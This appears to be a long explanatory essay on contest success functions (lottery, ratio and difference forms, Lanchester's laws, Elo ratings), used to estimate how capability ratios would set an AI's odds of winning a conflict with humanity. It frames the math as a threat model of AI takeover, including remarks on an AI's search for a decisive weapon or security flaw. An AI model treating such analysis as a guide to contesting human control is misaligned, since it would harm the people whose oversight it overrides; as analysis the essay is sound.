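# Contest success functions and how capability ratios translate into victory odds

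## Contests, odds and the question about superior intelligence

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's probability of winning based on what every side puts into the contest. Economists use these formulas to study lobbying, lawsuits, advertising, patent races, sport and war, where rivals compete for a prize by spending resources they cannot get back. Since the late 1950s, they have settled on a few standard forms, which differ mostly in how strongly an advantage raises the chance of winning.

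The same formulas bear on how likely an AI would be to win a conflict with people if it were ten or a thousand times more capable than its human opponents. Arguments on this point often rely on a comparison with chess. Converting a capability ratio into a probability requires a rule that connects the two, even when the ratio is large enough to sound decisive, and very different rules are available.

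One rule for turning capability into odds of victory is a lottery in which each unit of capability counts as one ticket. An AI with ten tickets against one wins 90.9% of the time, and an AI with a thousand against one wins 99.9% of the time. A much harsher rule comes from the equations of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) points out that the larger force in those equations, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win. A 1% advantage then guarantees victory just as a tenfold advantage does. If the outcome is pure luck, the AI's chance is 50% however capable it is.

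Models of AI competition already contain this choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two players racing towards superintelligence and computes the frontrunner's chance of victory from its lead in capability and the level of technological uncertainty. Even the smallest lead brings certain victory as that uncertainty shrinks to zero, but the same lead helps less as uncertainty grows. A number of this kind is generally called the decisiveness parameter, and most of the disagreement about a thousandfold advantage is about its value.

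### Contests, inputs and odds

*Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) defines a contest as a game in which each player exerts effort to raise their probability of winning a prize. For example, two firms are in a contest if each hires lobbyists to obtain the only import licence. A side's input, written x, is what it commits to the contest, such as the lobbyists' fees, 200 hours of legal work for a plaintiff, or an army's troops. Economists often call this input "effort", even when it consists of money or ammunition.

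The input to the formula is usually the product of a long chain of production. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe soldiers, pilots, engineers and weapons as ingredients of military capacity, and military capacity as an intermediate product that each side pits against the other's to produce a win or a loss. So "ten times more capable" is ambiguous, because it could refer to any stage of this chain. A system that designs drones ten times faster than people do won't put ten times as many in the air if factories and fuel set the limit.

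Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A side with a 75% chance has odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is zero for an even fight, positive for the favourite and negative by the same amount for the underdog.

| Odds | Chance of winning | Rival's chance | Log-odds (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 1 in 4 | 1.10 |
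| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 | 2.30 |
| 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 1 in 101 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 | 6.91 |

Odds are a better measure than percentages for lopsided fights because percentages bunch up near 100. Raising the favourite's chance of winning from 90.9% to 99.0% cuts the weaker side's chance to roughly a tenth of what it was, and so does raising it from 99.0% to 99.9%. Each step adds 2.30 to the favourite's log-odds, though the second looks trivial next to the first when expressed in percentages.

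### What every such formula must satisfy

The basic requirements are weak. Jia and colleagues require each side's chance of winning to lie between 0 and 1, and the two chances to add up to 1. This excludes draws, so some versions relax it. A side's chance must also rise with its own input, until it reaches certainty, and fall with its rival's. Lanchester's rule meets this last requirement only loosely, because extra troops matter only at the point where one army overtakes the other. Economists still count the rule as a limiting case, which they call the all-pay auction.

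Many formulas also assume symmetry, meaning that if the two sides swapped inputs, they would swap chances of winning. This assumption fails, for instance, when one side defends a prepared position and gets more out of the same forces. Where it holds, equal inputs give each side a 50% chance, and because a side's chance rises with its own input, the side with the larger input has a chance above 50%.

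Under these conditions alone, a tenfold advantage could mean a 51% chance of victory or a 99.99% chance. A narrower answer about a superior AI requires data or further assumptions about how the contest works.

### A chance of victory or a share of the prize

Hirshleifer allows the formula's output to be either a side's probability of winning an all-or-nothing contest or its share of the prize. A lawsuit over the custody of one painting fits the first reading. Advertising fits the second, since a firm that outspends its rival ten to one may end up with ten elevenths of the market.

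The readings are interchangeable for a contestant who cares only about the average return, because a 9.1% chance of a prize worth 100 and a guaranteed 9.1% of that prize both average 9.1. The difference matters to a contestant who would mind losing everything. People guaranteed an eleventh of the world's resources after a conflict with an AI would have a future, perhaps a tolerable one, whereas people with a one-in-eleven chance of keeping control would have a ten-in-eleven chance of losing it.

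The question of who would win concerns the first reading, the probability of total victory. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses this reading, with victory and defeat as the only possible outcomes and mutually exclusive. The share reading still deserves some attention because a conflict can end without total victory. Hirshleifer observes that a victor generally has to spend resources to locate and extract all the spoils, even from an enemy who has stopped resisting, so surrender need not mean losing everything. It is doubtful that this would protect people against an AI, because a very capable system might need less effort to find and take things. An argument should not treat a 9.1% share as a 9.1% chance of survival, or the reverse.

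### Fixed inputs and chosen inputs

So far the inputs have been fixed, but in most real contests each side decides how much to commit. That decision depends on its stake, V, which is how much it values winning. In the simplest models, a side's expected payoff is its stake multiplied by its chance of winning, minus the cost of its input. If a litigant values winning at 100, has a 50% chance of winning and spends 20 on lawyers, her expected payoff is 30.

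The lottery shows how a contest changes when each side chooses how much to spend. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) uses the example of two identical ticket buyers, Alan and Bob, who each value the prize at 100 and pay 1 per ticket. If each bought one ticket, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 49. But if Bob has one ticket, Alan does better with nine, which raise his chance to 90% and his expected payoff to 81. Bob reasons in the same way, and the purchases climb until both hold 25 tickets. Alan's expected payoff is then 25, and it would be slightly lower with either 20 tickets or 30. The same is true for Bob, so this is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only his own purchase. Their chances are even again, but together they have spent half the value of the prize.

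In that example, the sides' choices about how much to commit don't change the chance of winning, but in other contests they can. Hirshleifer works through a contest in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' inputs, and both sides get the same fighting power from each unit. When the prize is worth 100 to each side, neither commits anything and their chances are even. When it is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more commits about 66 units and the other commits nothing. The first side's chance of winning is then 93.3%, or odds of about 14 to 1, though it has no advantage in ability.

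"How likely is the AI to win?" can therefore mean two things. The first is the AI's chance of winning at given inputs, which a contest success function gives directly. The second is its chance after both sides have decided how hard to fight, which also depends on the stakes and the costs. Jia and colleagues deliberately keep costs and choices in the background when they compare formulas, which is sensible as long as the result isn't mistaken for a forecast. Even with the right formula, a capability ratio yields a forecast only when the inputs are fixed, for example because the fight is over before anyone can mobilise or because both sides have already committed all they have.

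### Where the formulas come from

The mathematics began as a theory of individual choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for the probability that a person picks one option out of several, and Jia and colleagues trace contest functions back to it. (They also note a model of competitive advertising from 1958 that already used the ratio of the rivals' spending.)

Economists came to contests through a different problem, the cost of monopoly. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of them tried to measure what monopolies cost society and got tiny figures, 0.07% of national product in one American estimate and 0.01% in another. Gordon Tullock thought the method overlooked the main expense. In his recollections, *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) gives the example of a firm that can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 in driving out its competitors.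 Proper accounts would show a profit of $1, so the monopoly would look almost harmless. He argued that theft has the same structure, since thieves and their prospective victims both invest in the outcome. Three journals rejected his article, two because they considered it wrong and one because it considered the point already well known, before it appeared in 1967 as *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Anne Krueger named the activity rent-seeking in 1974. Tullock's article on efficient rent-seeking followed in 1980. In his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Charles Rowley describes how Tullock later formalised the problem as a lottery in which players buy as many tickets as they like and one winning ticket is drawn.

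Hirshleifer applied the idea to military combat, election campaigns, strikes and sibling rivalry. He also complained that economists had used only one of two natural families of formulas, Tullock's, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the inputs. He thought the other family, in which the odds depend on the difference between the inputs, was closer to much of real warfare.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both families from axioms by listing simple properties and proving which formulas have them. The central property is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative chances of two contestants do not depend on what a third one does. If three contestants have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and the third drops out, the first two keep their odds of 5 to 3, so their chances become 62.5% and 37.5%. This property and the requirement that more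 input always helps together imply that each contestant has a score that rises with its own input, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

One further property determines how the score grows with the input. The result is the ratio form if doubling everybody's input leaves all the chances unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everybody's input does. Both properties are assumptions, and theorists are still relaxing them. In *Contest success functions with luck*, Yu (2025) studies scores that contain a fixed element of luck as well as input. In one example, three contestants with inputs of 2, 1 and 0 each start with one unit of luck, and the leader wins half the time. If all the inputs double, the leader wins five times in nine, although its input is still twice that of its nearest rival.

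Data could in principle show which property holds in a given kind of conflict. In 2011, Jia and Skaperdas judged the theory to be close to maturity but found very little empirical work that estimated such functions for war. Which property holds matters a good deal for a superior AI, because being "ten times more capable" determines its odds of winning only if ten against one gives the same odds as a thousand against a hundred, as the ratio form assumes.

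## The ratio form: odds as a power of relative strength

In the ratio form, a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its input to its rival's, raised to a power. With inputs x₁ and x₂,

odds for side 1 = (x₁ / x₂)^m

and, because the two chances add up to 1, side 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m).

The power m is the decisiveness parameter. At m = 1, the formula is Tullock's lottery, with one ticket per unit of input. Side 1's log-odds are m times the logarithm of the input ratio, so doubling the ratio multiplies the odds by 2^m, whether the ratio starts at 1 or 1,000. We assume for now that a unit of input is equally effective for both sides.

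### What an advantage is worth

The stronger side's chance of winning depends on both the ratio and m.

| Input ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 58.6% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 10 to 1 | 76.0% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 1 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

Doubling m squares the odds, and so does squaring the ratio. A tenfold advantage at m = 2 therefore gives the same odds as a hundredfold advantage at m = 1. If an AI is ten times as capable as people, taking m to be 1 when it is really 2 is as large an error as mistaking a hundredfold advantage for a tenfold one when m is 1.

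The formula also works backwards. The ratio a side needs for a given chance of winning is the odds raised to the power 1/m.

| Chance of winning | Ratio needed at m = 0.5 | Ratio needed at m = 1 | Ratio needed at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 998,001 | 999 | 31.6 |

The advantage needed for near-certain victory is small when m is high and extremely large when m is low. At m = 0.5, even an AI with a thousandfold advantage would lose about one conflict in 33.

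A third use is to calculate the m that someone's confidence implies, by dividing the log-odds of victory by the logarithm of the capability ratio. If the ratio form holds, anyone who thinks a tenfold advantage would give an AI a 99.9% chance of victory is committed to an m of about 3. With a thousandfold advantage, the same confidence implies an m of only about 1. Whether real contests have values like these is an empirical question.

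### Where extra input counts most

Hirshleifer plots one side's chance of winning against its own input, with its rival's input fixed at 100 units. If m is 1 or less, returns diminish from the first unit. At m = 1, the first 10 units raise the chance from zero to 9.1%, while going from 100 units to 110 adds only 2.4 percentage points.

If m is greater than 1, returns rise at first and fall later. At m = 2, the first 10 units add 1 point, going from 50 to 60 adds 6.5 points, and going from 100 to 110 adds 4.8. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where the input ratio is ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m) and the chance of winning is (m − 1)/(2m). For m = 2, that means about 58 units and a 25% chance. The chance at this point is below 50% for every finite m, so the curve is always steepest before the two sides are level. Hirshleifer thought this was wrong for armies, which in his view gain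 most when they go from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger.

These returns matter to a side that is far behind. If people faced an AI with ten times their input, doubling their own would raise their chance of winning from 9.1% to 16.7% at m = 1, but only from 1.0% to 3.8% at m = 2. At m = 2, each added unit would raise their chance by more than the one before until they had 58% of the AI's input, so a small effort would achieve very little.

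As m grows, the curve approaches a vertical step at equal inputs. A side with 1% more input than its rival wins 50.2% of the time at m = 1, 52.5% at m = 10, 73.0% at m = 100 and 99.995% at m = 1,000. The limit is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder is certain to win but everyone pays their bid. Jia and colleagues list lobbying, patent races and political campaigns among its applications.

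### The argument from scale

One justification for making the odds a power of the ratio comes from Skaperdas's axioms, under which each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total score. If multiplying everyone's input by the same number also leaves their chances unchanged, a property called scale invariance, the score must be a power of the input.

Suppose that going from 1 unit of input to 2 multiplies a contestant's score by 4. If a rival already has 2 units and both contestants double their inputs, their chances must stay the same, so going from 2 units to 4 must also multiply a score by 4. The same applies to going from 4 to 8. Inputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 therefore earn scores in the proportions 1, 4, 16 and 64, which are the squares of the inputs. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) proves that, in general, only a power of the input behaves this way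 if the score is continuous. One contestant's score may have a larger multiplier than another's, but all contestants must have the same exponent m, whose value the axioms do not determine.

Scale invariance is convenient because the odds don't depend on the unit of measurement. For example, two litigants have the same odds whether we measure their lawyers' time in hours or minutes.

The proof needs at least three contestants, however. With only two, there is no third party for the odds to be independent of, and scale invariance alone implies that the chances depend on the ratio, but not that the odds are a power of it. Yu gets the two-player formula only by treating the two-player contest as part of a larger one that obeys the axioms. This leaves a gap in the case for using the ratio form in a conflict between one AI and a united humanity. Anyone who relies on the axioms to justify it there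 also assumes that the same rule would hold if a second AI joined in or the human side split.

Scale invariance also explains an awkward feature of the ratio form, that a side with zero input is certain to lose to any opponent who commits anything. Suppose only one side commits something and its chance of winning is below 100%. Doubling its input should raise that chance. But since twice zero is zero, this also doubles every side's input, which should leave the chance unchanged. To avoid this contradiction, the chance must already be 100%.

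If neither side commits anything, the formula divides zero by zero. Many economists give each side an even chance in this case. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* question whether a pure lottery rightly describes a contest in which nobody makes an effort. They also point out that the smallest input by one side would still make its chance of victory jump from even to certain.

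Yu instead keeps a fixed element of luck, or headstart, in each score and applies scale invariance only to the part that effort creates. If m is 1 and each side has a headstart worth one unit, a side that puts in nothing against an opponent's 9 units has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. A headstart matters less as inputs grow, so it would give people little protection against an AI that could keep increasing its inputs.

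### Luck that multiplies effort

The ratio form also follows from some models in which each side's performance is its input multiplied by a random shock and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues credit Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley with the first derivation of this type, in 1992. Hirshleifer and Riley assumed that the shocks follow an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily rarer, and derived the ratio form with m = 1 for two contestants.

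*A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) uses the inverse exponential distribution instead. In its simplest version, a shock is smaller than z with probability exp(−z^(−m)). A side with input x performs below a level y when its shock is smaller than y/x, which happens with probability exp(−x^m · y^(−m)). The input enters this expression only as x^m, and comparing the two sides' performances gives the ratio form with the same m.

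This makes m a measure of noise, which is everything apart from inputs and effectiveness that affects who wins. Comparing a lucky shock, which only one in ten shocks exceeds, with an unlucky one, which only one in ten falls below, shows how much noise a given m implies. In Jia's distribution, the lucky shock is 22 times the unlucky one at m = 1, 4.7 times at m = 2, and 478 times at m = 0.5. The simple lottery therefore describes a very noisy contest, and anyone who thinks luck rarely changes a side's performance by more than a factor of five should expect m to be around 2 or higher.

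*A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2008) shows that with three or more contestants, multiplicative luck of this kind yields the ratio form only if it follows the inverse exponential distribution. With two contestants, other distributions also work, including the exponential. Many others give a different formula, and the difference is largest in lopsided contests. Suppose the logarithm of the shock follows a bell curve, an equally natural assumption, and the curve is wide enough that a tenfold advantage wins 90.9% of the time, as in the lottery. A thousandfold advantage then leaves the weaker side about 1 chance in 32,000, compared with 1 in 1,001 in the lottery. Both rules are scale-invariant and agree exactly at ten to one, so results from moderately unequal contests could support either and still leave the weaker side's chance against a vastly superior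 AI uncertain by a factor of about 30.

### The best of many attempts

A third derivation uses a model of competition in research. Jia and colleagues describe the model, which comes from *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) and extends *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999). Several firms pay for experiments, and each experiment produces an idea whose value is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each firm submits its best idea, and the best idea overall wins the patent.

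If one firm runs ten experiments and its rival runs one, there are eleven ideas, each equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins ten times in eleven. This is the ratio form with m = 1, and it holds whether good ideas are common or extremely rare. The lottery follows from the model rather than being assumed, although inputs have to be whole numbers of experiments.

The result depends on the draws being independent and equally good. A thousand copies of one AI system that tend to have the same ideas would count as far fewer than a thousand draws, and an AI whose worst idea was better than any human idea would need only one draw to win.

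Baye and Hoppe found a similar equivalence for patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery wins. If discoveries arrive at random and one laboratory makes them at ten times the rate of the other, it comes first ten times in eleven. The odds equal the ratio of discovery rates, which need not grow in proportion to spending. If a laboratory has to quadruple its budget to double its rate, the odds depend on the square root of the budget ratio, and m is 0.5.

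Fu and Lu connect Jia's model with the argument from luck. The inverse exponential distribution is closely related to the one statisticians use for the largest of many random values, and a side with input x in the model performs exactly like the best of x^m independent shocks. At m = 2, a side with 3 units against 1 is like a firm with nine experiments against a rival's one, and it wins 90% of the time.

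Fu and Lu conclude that the ratio form suits contests that reward each side's best attempt. In weightlifting, for example, only the most successful lift counts, and architects submit only their best design to a competition. An AI's search for one overwhelming weapon or one unnoticed security flaw might also fit. A long war probably would not, because its outcome depends on the accumulated results of many engagements, and good and bad luck partly cancel out across them.

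### Lanchester's laws of combat

Lanchester's equations describe that kind of accumulation deterministically. Each side wears the other down at a rate that depends on the forces engaged, until one side has nobody left.

In hand-to-hand combat, each fighter can engage only one enemy at a time, so a larger force cannot use all its fighters at once. The linear law therefore defines a side's fighting strength as its numbers multiplied by the effectiveness of each member. If 1,000 fighters meet 500 of equal quality, the larger side wins with 500 survivors.

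With aimed fire at a distance, everyone can shoot at once. If A and B are the numbers still fighting, and a and b are the effectiveness of each member, side A loses members at the rate bB and side B at the rate aA. The difference aA² − bB² stays constant, so the side with the larger term at the start wins. A side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law. The force of 1,000 now destroys the 500 and keeps 866 of its own, because its numerical advantage grows as the enemy shrinks.

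Quality makes up for smaller numbers much less under the square law than under the linear law. A side outnumbered ten to one needs to be ten times as effective per member to match its opponent under the linear law, and a hundred times as effective under the square law. An AI whose machines were each a thousand times as effective as a human soldier could hold off 1,000 soldiers per machine under the linear law, but only about 32 per machine under the square law.

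The square in the square law determines how numbers and quality combine into strength, whereas m determines how reliably the stronger side wins, so the square is different from setting m = 2. Under both laws the stronger side always wins, which corresponds to an infinite m.

That certainty comes from leaving out chance. If every shot hits or misses at random, the equations describe only the average course of a battle. Random hits and misses largely cancel out between armies of 100,000, but much less between squads of ten, so a 10% advantage in numbers is close to decisive for the army and only a modest help to the squad. The same ratio therefore gives different odds at different scales, which contradicts the ratio form's central assumption, and the best-fitting m rises with the size of the forces. Luck that affects a whole side at once, such as bad weather or a broken code, doesn't cancel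 out this way, so scale invariance is more plausible where such luck decides the outcome.

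## The difference form and the choice of scale

In the difference form, a side's odds depend on how many units of input it leads by, whether the two inputs are large or small. Hirshleifer's version uses the logistic curve:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x₂ − x₁))).

Side 1's log-odds are therefore k(x₁ − x₂), where k is the decisiveness parameter. Each extra unit of input multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^k. At k = 0.04, the value in Hirshleifer's numerical examples, one more unit raises the odds by about 4%, and a lead of 58 units gives odds of 10 to 1.

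In Skaperdas's axioms, adding the same amount to every contestant's input leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Going from 0 units to 1 must therefore multiply a contestant's score by the same factor as going from 100 to 101, so the score grows exponentially with input.

Unlike m, k depends on the unit of measurement. A k of 0.04 per soldier equals 40 per thousand soldiers, so a value estimated for one kind of contest doesn't carry over to another that measures inputs differently.

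### Hirshleifer's reasons

Hirshleifer disliked that a side with no input is certain to lose under the ratio form. Under the logistic form, such a side still has some chance. Against an opponent with 100 units, it wins 11.9% of the time at k = 0.02 and 1.8% of the time at k = 0.04. The logistic form also allows one side to submit without a fight in equilibrium, which never happens under the ratio form.

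The logistic curve also has rising returns until the two sides are equal, as he thought it should for armies, and falling returns after that. At k = 0.04 and against an opponent with 100 units, a side's first 10 units add 0.9 percentage points to its chance of winning. Going from 90 units to 100 adds 9.9 points, and going from 190 to 200 adds only 0.9.

Hirshleifer offered modest evidence for this. He cited the military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose curves for Second World War battles between Allied and German forces were steepest slightly away from equality, a shift Dupuy attributed to the greater effectiveness of German units. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, adds Clausewitz's remark that each partial success matters more as a battle gets closer to a reversal. Even if the curve is steepest at equality, it need not be logistic, because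 many other functions of the lead are also steepest there.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where there are refuges, where information is poor, and where the winning side gets tired or distracted. He reasoned that a defeated side need not lose everything under these less ideal conditions.

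That explains why a side with no input might keep something, but not why the odds should depend on the lead. Yu's headstarts also protect a side with no input, and they don't require the difference form. A refuge might also let the loser keep some of the prize without giving it any chance of victory. In a conflict with an AI, Hirshleifer's conditions could favor different forms, since people would have many places to hide but machines might not tire.

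### Small and large contests

With k = 0.04, the difference form gives a side with 20 units against 10 a 60% chance of winning, and a side with 200 against 100 a 98% chance. The ratio form gives the same chance in both cases, which is 66.7% when m = 1.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, tests intuitions about the two forms with three battles: 2 fighters against 1, 1,001 against 1,000, and 2,000 against 1,000. In the difference form, the larger side has the same odds of winning at 1,001 against 1,000 as at 2 against 1. In the ratio form, its odds at 2,000 against 1,000 are the same as at 2 against 1. Both results are easy to doubt, because one extra fighter seems to matter less among a thousand, and a twofold advantage may be more reliable in a large battle than in a small one.

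Hirshleifer himself later recognised the problem with extra fighters. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, quote his observation that the difference form gives 1,000 soldiers against 999 the same odds as 3 against 2. He thought that any reasonable allowance for chance would give the weaker side a better chance of winning the larger battle than the smaller one.

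The two forms give different odds because they rest on different assumptions about luck. Jia and colleagues describe a derivation of the logistic formula in which each side's performance is its input plus a random shock drawn from the extreme value distribution. At k = 0.04, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 32 units of input, regardless of the size of the contest. Shocks of that size often overturn a lead of 10 units but rarely one of 100. In Jia's derivation of the ratio form, luck multiplies input instead, so its effect grows in proportion to the size of the forces.

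The better assumption depends on the source of the luck. An epidemic that removes a fifth of an army acts as a multiplier, but a windfall of fixed size, such as the capture of one enemy ship, is closer to an addition.

### Which scale adds up

If we put the logarithms of the inputs into the difference form, side 1's log-odds become

k(ln x₁ − ln x₂) = k ln(x₁ / x₂),

which is the ratio form with m = k. The two forms are therefore the same formula on different scales of capability, and the dispute between them is about which scale adds up. In the difference form, equal steps are equal additions, such as ten more soldiers each time. In the ratio form, they are equal multiplications, such as twice as many soldiers each time.

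On the logarithmic scale, a side with no input is infinitely far behind, which also explains why it always loses in the ratio form. The equivalence also weakens Hirshleifer's argument about returns, because where the curve is steepest depends on whether we measure increases in absolute or percentage terms. In the ratio form, adding ten soldiers raises a side's chance of winning most while it is still behind, but a small percentage increase raises it most when the sides are level.

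When inputs come in natural units, such as soldiers or dollars, researchers can use data to test which scale fits better. Intelligence has no obvious natural unit. A test score may be more like a temperature in degrees Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

There are also scales between the two. In Hwang's integrated form, side 1's log-odds are

k(x₁^(1−ρ) − x₂^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ).

This is the difference form when ρ is 0, and it approaches the ratio form as ρ approaches 1. When side 2 adds one unit, side 1 must add (x₁/x₂)^ρ units to keep the same chance of winning. A side with 2,000 fighters against 1,000 must add one fighter for each new enemy fighter in the difference form, two in the ratio form, and 1.41 on average when ρ is 0.5.

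The next table sets all three formulas to give the stronger side a 60% chance with 20 units against 10.

| Inputs | Difference form | Integrated form, ρ = 0.5 | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 110 against 100 | 60% | 54% | 51% |
| 200 against 100 | 98% | 78% | 60% |

Only the middle column fits both intuitions about large battles. For nearly equal sides, ρ describes how fast luck grows with the size of the contest. Luck doesn't grow at all when ρ is 0, and it grows in proportion to size when ρ is 1. If each soldier's luck is independent of everyone else's, the army's total luck grows with the square root of its numbers, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.5 and is another reason to expect something like the middle column. Still, Hwang's estimate from seventeenth-century European battles is close to 1, the value for the ratio form.

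*Relative difference contest success function* (Beviá and Corchón, 2015) combines the two forms differently. It makes a side's chance of winning depend on the relative difference between the sides' inputs, meaning the lead as a proportion of the total. Doubling both inputs leaves the relative difference unchanged, so only their ratio matters. If a side's chance is 1/2 plus half the relative difference, the formula simplifies to x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which is Tullock's lottery. If it is 1/2 plus the whole relative difference, a side with three times its rival's input is certain to win.

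Chakravarty and Maharaj (2014), in *New contest success functions*, start from the axioms instead and derive all the formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two invariance properties. Skaperdas's ratio and difference forms are special cases.

The ratio form remains more popular than the difference form, but its popularity is weak evidence of how real conflicts work. Jia and colleagues explain that the difference form often has no equilibrium in which each side settles on one level of effort, which makes it harder to use in models.

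### Elo ratings

The Elo rating, best known from chess, is a skill score on which a gap of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of 10 to 1. (The odds are "expected" because a draw counts as half a win.) If the players' ratings are R₁ and R₂, player 1's odds are

10^((R₁ − R₂) / 400).

The Elo formula is a difference form when the input is the rating R, with k about 0.0058 per point. It is also a ratio form with m = 1 when the input is the player's strength, defined as 10^(R/400). By that definition, a player rated 2,800 is 10 times as strong as one rated 2,400 and 100 times as strong as one rated 2,000.

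Both readings give identical predictions, but mixing them leads to mistakes. The fact that a rating of 2,800 is 17% higher than one of 2,400 has no meaning, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change that percentage without changing anyone's odds.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages note that the World Chess Federation ranks players with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer strength from paired comparisons. The model estimates players' strengths from the results of their games, whereas an army's size can be counted before the battle. An Elo gap between a program and a person therefore already includes the decisiveness of the game, and raising the odds to a further power would count that decisiveness twice.

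The choice of form becomes a factual question again when we use a resource to explain ratings. If every tenfold increase in computing power added 200 points to a program's rating, its odds would grow with the square root of its computing power, which is the ratio form with m = 0.5. If every additional processor added the same number of points, the difference form would hold for the number of processors.

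Ratings also rely on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If Alice has odds of 10 to 1 against Bob, and Bob has odds of 10 to 1 against Carol, Alice must have odds of 100 to 1 against Carol, even if the two have never played. Very large rating gaps are often based on chains like this, because a match between very unequal players provides little information unless the weaker player wins.

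### How rare upsets are

The difference form doesn't have to be logistic when there are only two sides. Ewerhart analyses a general version in which a side's chance of winning can be almost any smooth, symmetric function of its lead, depending on the distribution of the noise. The weaker side wins only if the noise favours it by more than the stronger side's lead, so when the lead is large, the weaker side's chance depends on the tails of the distribution (how often extreme noise occurs).

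Comparing logistic noise with normal noise, which follows a bell curve, shows how much this matters. The linear form from Che and Gale (2000), *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, is a third case. Each unit of lead adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of winning until that chance reaches 100%. Ewerhart notes that this form corresponds to uniform noise, where all values within a fixed range are equally likely and no others occur.

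Suppose a lead of one unit gives the stronger side a 60% chance of winning in all three cases. The weaker side's chances are then as follows.

| Lead of the stronger side | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 2.5 |
| 5 units | 1 in 8.6 | 1 in 9.7 | none |
| 10 units | 1 in 59 | 1 in 177 | none |
| 20 units | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 5 million | none |

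With logistic noise, each additional unit of lead divides the weaker side's odds by 1.5. With normal noise, the divisor grows with each unit. With uniform noise, each unit adds 10 percentage points to the stronger side's chance, so a lead of five units guarantees victory. Noise with fatter tails gives the weaker side a better chance at large leads. With Cauchy noise, in which extreme values are fairly common, the weaker side still wins about once in 21 contests at a lead of 20 units.

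At a lead of five units, the weaker side wins 11.6% of the time under the logistic curve and 10.3% under the normal curve. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take around 2,000 contests at that lead.

The table also applies to ratios if one unit of lead means a doubling of capability, which makes ten units roughly a thousandfold advantage. If an AI with twice the capability of its human opponents would win 60% of the time, one with a thousand times their capability would leave them 1 chance in 59 with logistic noise, 1 in 177 with normal noise, and none with uniform noise. Uniform noise gives Che and Gale's linear form, and Cubel and Sanchez-Pages show that their generalisation of that form is scale-invariant when it uses the logarithms of the inputs.

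Normally distributed noise is a natural assumption when luck is the sum of many small, independent events. But very rare upsets may have different causes from ordinary variation. If one conflict in 1,000 were decided by an event unrelated to either side's capability, such as a severe solar storm, and each side were equally likely to benefit, the weaker side's chance could never fall below 1 in 2,000, however large the stronger side's lead. Anyone who claims that people would have only a one-in-a-million chance against a superior AI therefore has to rule out such accidents, as well as show that the AI is far more capable.

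## Three ways intelligence can enter the formula

A side that is more intelligent than its rival might get more out of each soldier, dollar or processor, which multiplies its input. It might also make fewer mistakes, which reduces the noise, or be better at choosing fights that suit it, which changes the decisiveness parameter m. Where intelligence enters the formula determines what it can do for a side with few resources, and whether enough of it can make victory certain.

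### Intelligence as a multiplier of effort

The effectiveness ratio, θ, is how many times more an AI gets from a unit of input than people do. In the ratio form, the AI's odds of winning become

(θ · x_AI / x_H)^m,

where x_AI is the AI's input and x_H is the human side's. The quantity raised to the power m is the AI's effective ratio.

Under this formula, intelligence can substitute for resources, since doubling θ has the same effect as doubling the AI's input. An AI with θ = 10 has an effective ratio of 10 if it has the same resources as the human side, but with a hundredth of those resources its ratio is 0.1 and it usually loses. The table shows how often an AI wins with a hundredth of the human side's resources.

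| θ | Effective ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

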